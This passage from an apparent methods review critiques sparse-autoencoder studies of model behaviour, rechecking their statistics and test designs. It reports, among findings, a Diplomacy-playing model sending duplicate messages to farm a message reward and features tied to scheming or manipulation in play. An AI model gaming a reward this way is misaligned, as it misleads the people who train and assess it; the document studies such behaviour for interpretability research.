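3. Rank the features by how closely that number follows the training step. Four kinds of number and two measures of correlation give eight rankings, which the researchers pooled.
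4. Have a language model label the leading features and drop those it rates as uninteresting.
5. Have a language model sort the remaining features into themes, keeping those that rise during training apart from those that fall, and write a description of each theme that quotes typical words.

Yan and colleagues call each theme a meta-feature. One meta-feature combined four features, including those for Napoleon and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Any of the four on its own could have looked like a quirk of vocabulary.

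The rankings may partly reflect how much the player wrote. Total strength, paired with one of the correlation measures, produced the largest share of successful hypotheses. But writing more raises the total for almost any feature, and the message reward encouraged the player to write more. About 60% of the features rose with training.

For comparison, the researchers also generated hypotheses without an SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each transcript and then each batch of summaries, and Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed ways the player had changed.

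The three sources of hypotheses did very differently depending on the test.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts' ratings of helpfulness | Helped language models | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |

### What the experts rated

The experts were three developers of the Diplomacy training environment. Each read 54 hypotheses, with three examples per hypothesis, without knowing where the hypotheses came from. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was helpful (they would want to explore it further and could do so) and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. Unlike DECODE's experts, they weren't checking whether labels fitted features.

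Three experts each judged 20 hypotheses of each kind, so the scores of 0.85 and 0.63 correspond to 51 and 38 positive answers out of 60. Grouping may not explain the whole gap, because the grouped features had already passed the filter for interestingness, while the single features were a random sample from the 200 most correlated with training. The researchers did separate the two factors in the test with language models. Filtering alone improved the single features, but not to the level of the groups, and the groups did about as well without the filter as with it.

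### Hints for language models

In the second test, a language model received two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and chose which came later. It then chose again with a hypothesis as a hint, such as "Increases with training: issuing ultimatums". Three models did this, and a hypothesis passed if it significantly raised their combined accuracy.

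Yan and colleagues took one of the two passages from places where the feature fired strongly and the other from anywhere in the player's messages. When the hypothesis was that something increases, they chose the late passage for its strong firing.

Choosing the late passage because it contains the behaviour can make a hint look useful even when the behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose ultimatums appear in 2% of passages throughout training. The late passage will always contain one, but the early passage will contain one in only 2% of pairs. A judge who follows the hint and picks the passage with the ultimatum will be right about 99% of the time. If both passages were chosen at random, the hint would not improve the judge's accuracy.

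The researchers repeated the test with random passages on both sides. The average gain from features was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 8.0 in the main version, while the gain from summaries was 8.3 points in both. The similar results are reassuring, though a little odd, since two random passages will often contain nothing that the hint describes. The average for features also combines grouped and single features, and the gains reported for the best groups were much larger, between 34 and 53 points.

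The grouped features had another advantage because the grouping prompt included an instruction to write descriptions specific enough for a monitor to tell early training from late, which is what the test measures. The language model had no such instruction when it labelled single features. Some of the rise from 45% to 90% may therefore come from longer descriptions with more quoted words. A fair comparison would have required rewriting the single-feature labels in the same way.

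Some of the p-values don't fit the test as described. Yan and colleagues report 50 pairs for each hypothesis. A gain of 35 points over 50 pairs should have a p-value of about 0.02 or less, even with only one judge, but they report 0.071. They count nine single features and three summaries as having passed, but none of the examples they list for either is significant. They may have used fewer pairs for some hypotheses or corrected the p-values for multiple testing.

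The judges agreed far more when they had a hint. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses provide a real shared signal. They probably do, but the signal could simply be that one passage contains the words in the hint.

### Hints for people

In the third test, 32 volunteers did the same task. Each judged five pairs of passages without a hint and then the same five pairs with one. The study collected 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, of which 12 came from grouped features and six from summaries.

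That is about 15 answers per hypothesis, but only about half of them came with a hint. Each person gave at most five answers with a hint, so there were at most 160 of these, or fewer than nine per hypothesis on average. The reported accuracies fit such small counts. For example, 0.89 is 8 out of 9, 0.83 is 5 out of 6, and 0.71 is 5 out of 7.

Yan and colleagues describe a paired design that compares people's accuracy on each set of pairs with and without the hint. But every gain they report equals the accuracy with the hint minus 0.48, allowing for rounding. Accuracy without the hint is unlikely to have been 48% for all 18 sets, so they seem to have used one average no-hint accuracy for all of them.

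The single baseline matters because some pairs are harder than others. The worst hypothesis was that the player struggled less with the tool for submitting orders as training went on. Nobody who saw it answered correctly, which was reported as a loss of 48 points. The actual loss could be anywhere from zero, if people also got those five pairs wrong without the hypothesis, to 100 points, if they got them all right.

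The samples are also small. With eight answers and a true accuracy of 48%, the standard error is about 18 points. Fifteen of the 18 results are within two standard errors of no effect, so we can't tell from the study which particular hypotheses help. Practice effects are another problem, because everyone saw the pairs without hints first and may have answered differently on the second reading.

The difference between the two sources is more convincing. Accuracy averaged 57% across hypotheses with hints from features and about 32% with hints from summaries. The summaries did worse partly because the passages were short. One summary hypothesis was that the player became less likely to lose all its territory early in the game, which nobody could see in a few sentences. Experts who think about whole games could reasonably find that hypothesis helpful, so their high ratings of the summaries don't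 contradict the test.

Several hypotheses appear in both the tests with language models and the tests with people, worded slightly differently. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Hypothesis | Source | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" | Grouped features | +42 | +52 |
| Adopting an imperial persona | Grouped features | +47 | +35 |
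| Moving aggressively against Germany | Summaries | +20 | +41 |
| Writing in foreign languages | Grouped features | +34 | −28 |
| Offering peace while planning an attack | Summaries | +27 | −23 |

Foreign languages should be the easiest behaviour in the table to spot, but people did poorly on them. Yan and colleagues attribute this to several of the pairs containing no foreign language. However, they also say they used the features' activations to choose passages for the human test. If so, these features were firing on text that didn't fit their description, and the poor result reflects bad labels rather than people's ability to recognise the behaviour.

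A better test would draw both passages at random, or at least report results both ways. It would show each person a given pair only once, with or without the hint, and compute a separate baseline for each hypothesis. It would also include false hints, such as naming a behaviour that didn't change or reversing the direction of one that did, to measure how much people gain from having any hint. It would need about 93 answers per hypothesis in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%.

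### Putting the hypotheses into a prompt

Yan and colleagues also tried using the hypotheses to improve play. They gave the original, untrained model a prompt listing ten behaviours expected to go with success, each with three examples from the transcripts. Playing France, the model scored an average of 43.65 with this prompt and 38.20 with the standard one, an improvement of about 14%.

The study reports ten games in each condition, standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24, and a t-statistic of 2.91 with p = 0.006. The t-statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error:

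t = (43.65 − 38.20) ÷ √((8.06² + 2.24²) ÷ n)

With n = 10 games per condition, t is 2.06 and p is between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test. With n = 20, t is 2.91 and p is 0.006, as reported. Either the researchers played 40 games instead of 20, or they used the total number of games in the formula instead of the number per condition. In the second case, the evidence that the prompt helped is borderline.

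Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the SAE was responsible. The prompt included 30 passages from trained play, and a model could learn from these without their headings. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, also match hypotheses that the study elsewhere credits to the summaries. A control prompt with passages chosen at random from the same stage of training would show what the features added.

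The descriptions also fit their examples loosely. The third example under the heading for private reflection on manipulation in the player's diary is a public message to all the other powers about France's interests in Iberia. Someone using that heading to search transcripts for scheming would also find ordinary diplomacy.

### Duplicate messages and the tool that ends a phase

Two findings are easier to trust because anyone can check them against the game log.

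One feature that rose during the successful run responded to duplicate messages. The player had an incentive to send them, since 50 messages earn as much reward as capturing a supply centre. While reading these transcripts, the researchers noticed that the player had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They found a second feature that tracked this, and confirmed both behaviours with a keyword search.

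The feature led the researchers to the messages, but they found the diary entries by reading. They used the keyword search as a record of events. Yan and colleagues say that the search validates the features' accuracy, but their account gives no precision or recall. Agreement between two curves over 25 training steps would be weaker evidence than either measure, because many things rise during training, and the feature could follow the count of duplicates from step to step while often firing on the wrong messages.

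The length of the spans also limits recall. Gemma processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it can't recognise a repeated message if the earlier copy is further back than that. Because the spans start every 512 tokens, two copies are certain to share a span only if they are within about 512 tokens of each other. In a transcript of 50,000 tokens, a player could repeat itself many times without any two copies sharing a span. The keyword search has no such limit, so comparing its results with the feature's would show how many duplicates the feature misses for this reason.

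The failed run and the successful one earned similar rewards until step 9. At each step, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a transcript came from. Its AUROC reached 0.8 at step 6 and was nearly perfect after step 9. Most of this separation came from one feature, which rose sharply in the successful run from step 6 and stayed flat in the failed one. The researchers inspected the feature and found that it responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the failed run never learned to use that tool properly.

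This diagnosis is useful, and the SAE provided it three steps before the reward did. It is less clearly an early warning, because the classifier learned to separate two runs whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Someone watching a new run wouldn't have a good run and a bad run to compare. With only one of each, we also can't tell whether failing to learn the tool usually predicts a failed run. The SAE helped identify what to count, but once someone knows that the tool matters, counting correct calls to it in the log is simpler than running Gemma over the transcripts.

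The imperial persona is harder to check because nobody logs it. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 to 50 keywords for each feature, then counted them in the player's messages and diary, adjusting for length. The counts rose along with the features, and uses of "empire" and royal titles jumped at step 13. This supports the claim that the vocabulary changed, but it is a weaker check than searching for duplicate messages because the keywords describe the same thing as the feature.

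### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

The Diplomacy study adapted a social science method from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025). *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* used the method to look for what distinguishes headlines that get more clicks from those that get fewer, reviews that give higher ratings from those that give lower ones, and speeches by Republicans from those by Democrats.

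The method turns each text into a single list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, and trains a small SAE on the embeddings of the texts being studied, rather than on a language model's activations for each token. A regression that sets most weights to zero then picks the 20 features that best predict the outcome. GPT-4o writes three candidate labels for each feature, and the method keeps the one that best separates the feature's strong firings from its weak ones.

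In the final check, GPT-4o-mini reads texts that played no part in choosing the features and marks whether each label applies, without using the features' activations. A second regression uses these marks to predict the outcome, and a label counts as a finding only if it is still significant at p < 0.0025 with the other 19 labels included. Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 labels passed, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Nobody selected these texts for strong firings, so the result avoids the main weakness of the Diplomacy test.

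Movva and colleagues also proved when a label will inherit a feature's ability to predict. Scale the outcome to run from 0 to 1, and let S be the gap between its average in texts where something is present and its average in the others. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) ÷ q

where m is the lower of the precision and recall of the feature's firings against the concept in the label, and q is the lower of two shares, the share of texts where the feature is silent and the share without the concept.

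Suppose a feature fires on 5% of headlines and S is 0.30. If its precision for the concept is 90% and its recall is 80%, the penalty is about 0.21, so the label's own gap must be at least 0.09. If its precision is 40%, like the duplicate-message feature's in the earlier example, the penalty is over 0.6, which is larger than S, so the formula doesn't guarantee any gap. The label might still predict the outcome, but someone would have to test whether it does.

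Labels that fit their features better also predicted ratings better. The researchers generated ten labels for each of 20 features from restaurant reviews, then compared the best-fitting set with the worst-fitting set. The best set explained 76% of the variation in ratings on new reviews, and the worst explained 61%. One feature's best label, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% on its own, while its worst label, about the management responding to a problem, explained almost nothing.

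The method was less exact in a test where the right answers were known. Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles on five topics and tested whether the method could recover those topics. It found all five at least approximately, but the average F1 was 0.58. The label for episodes of *The Simpsons* scored 0.92. The label for historical battles scored 0.36, partly because the topic covered only battles since 1800.

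To check whether the findings were new, they also controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had listed as typical of one party or the other in Congress. Of 33 significant labels that the SAE method produced for the speeches, 28 still helped to predict the party in this regression.

A label can pass all these tests and still mislead. In congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled both houses and so managed much of the daily business. In another Congress, the phrase might point to Democrats. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that researchers can control for such factors. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates hypotheses at large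 scale and runs formal statistical tests on all of them.

### A phrase anyone can search for

Jiang and colleagues checked their hypotheses in a similar way. After comparing the features in two collections of responses, they had a language-model judge decide whether each response showed the proposed trait. The judge confirmed the finding about Grok-4 and ambiguities, with a gap of 20 percentage points over the nearest other model, and found a gap of 46 points for inviting further interaction. Because the judge sees only the text, it can catch a wrong label, but its decisions about vague traits are still subjective.

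Reading the text also matters because the labels can be strange. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post on the same project, the researchers rewrote responses in an "organized" tone and looked for the features that changed most. One of the top three had a label about Qt, a programming toolkit, and other technology terms beginning with Q. The feature may have been responding to questions marked "Q". When they looked for features that occur together, many pairs came from poor labels or from one token that triggered both features. The method's groupings of tweets by sentiment and emotion also failed to match human labels.

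Jiang and colleagues tested whether features could reveal unexpected correlations by adding ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the combinations, while a language model reading the same texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

The best example concerns Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses. Reading the examples showed that this was because many answers to maths problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the training data.

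Jiang and colleagues then asked whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, and what triggered it. They wrote new prompts that varied five traits, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 used the sentence when a prompt had both of these traits. It sometimes did so even for coding problems, which didn't follow the pattern in the training data. The standard instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the sentence.

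A text search shows whether the sentence is there, so confirming this takes no SAE, label or judge. The new prompts also provide evidence beyond the correlation in the training data, because the researchers chose the traits and watched the response change.

It is less certain that an SAE was needed to find the sentence. A language model that read the same data missed the correlation, but simply counting the phrases that recur in answers to maths problems might have found it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without them achieved similar results.
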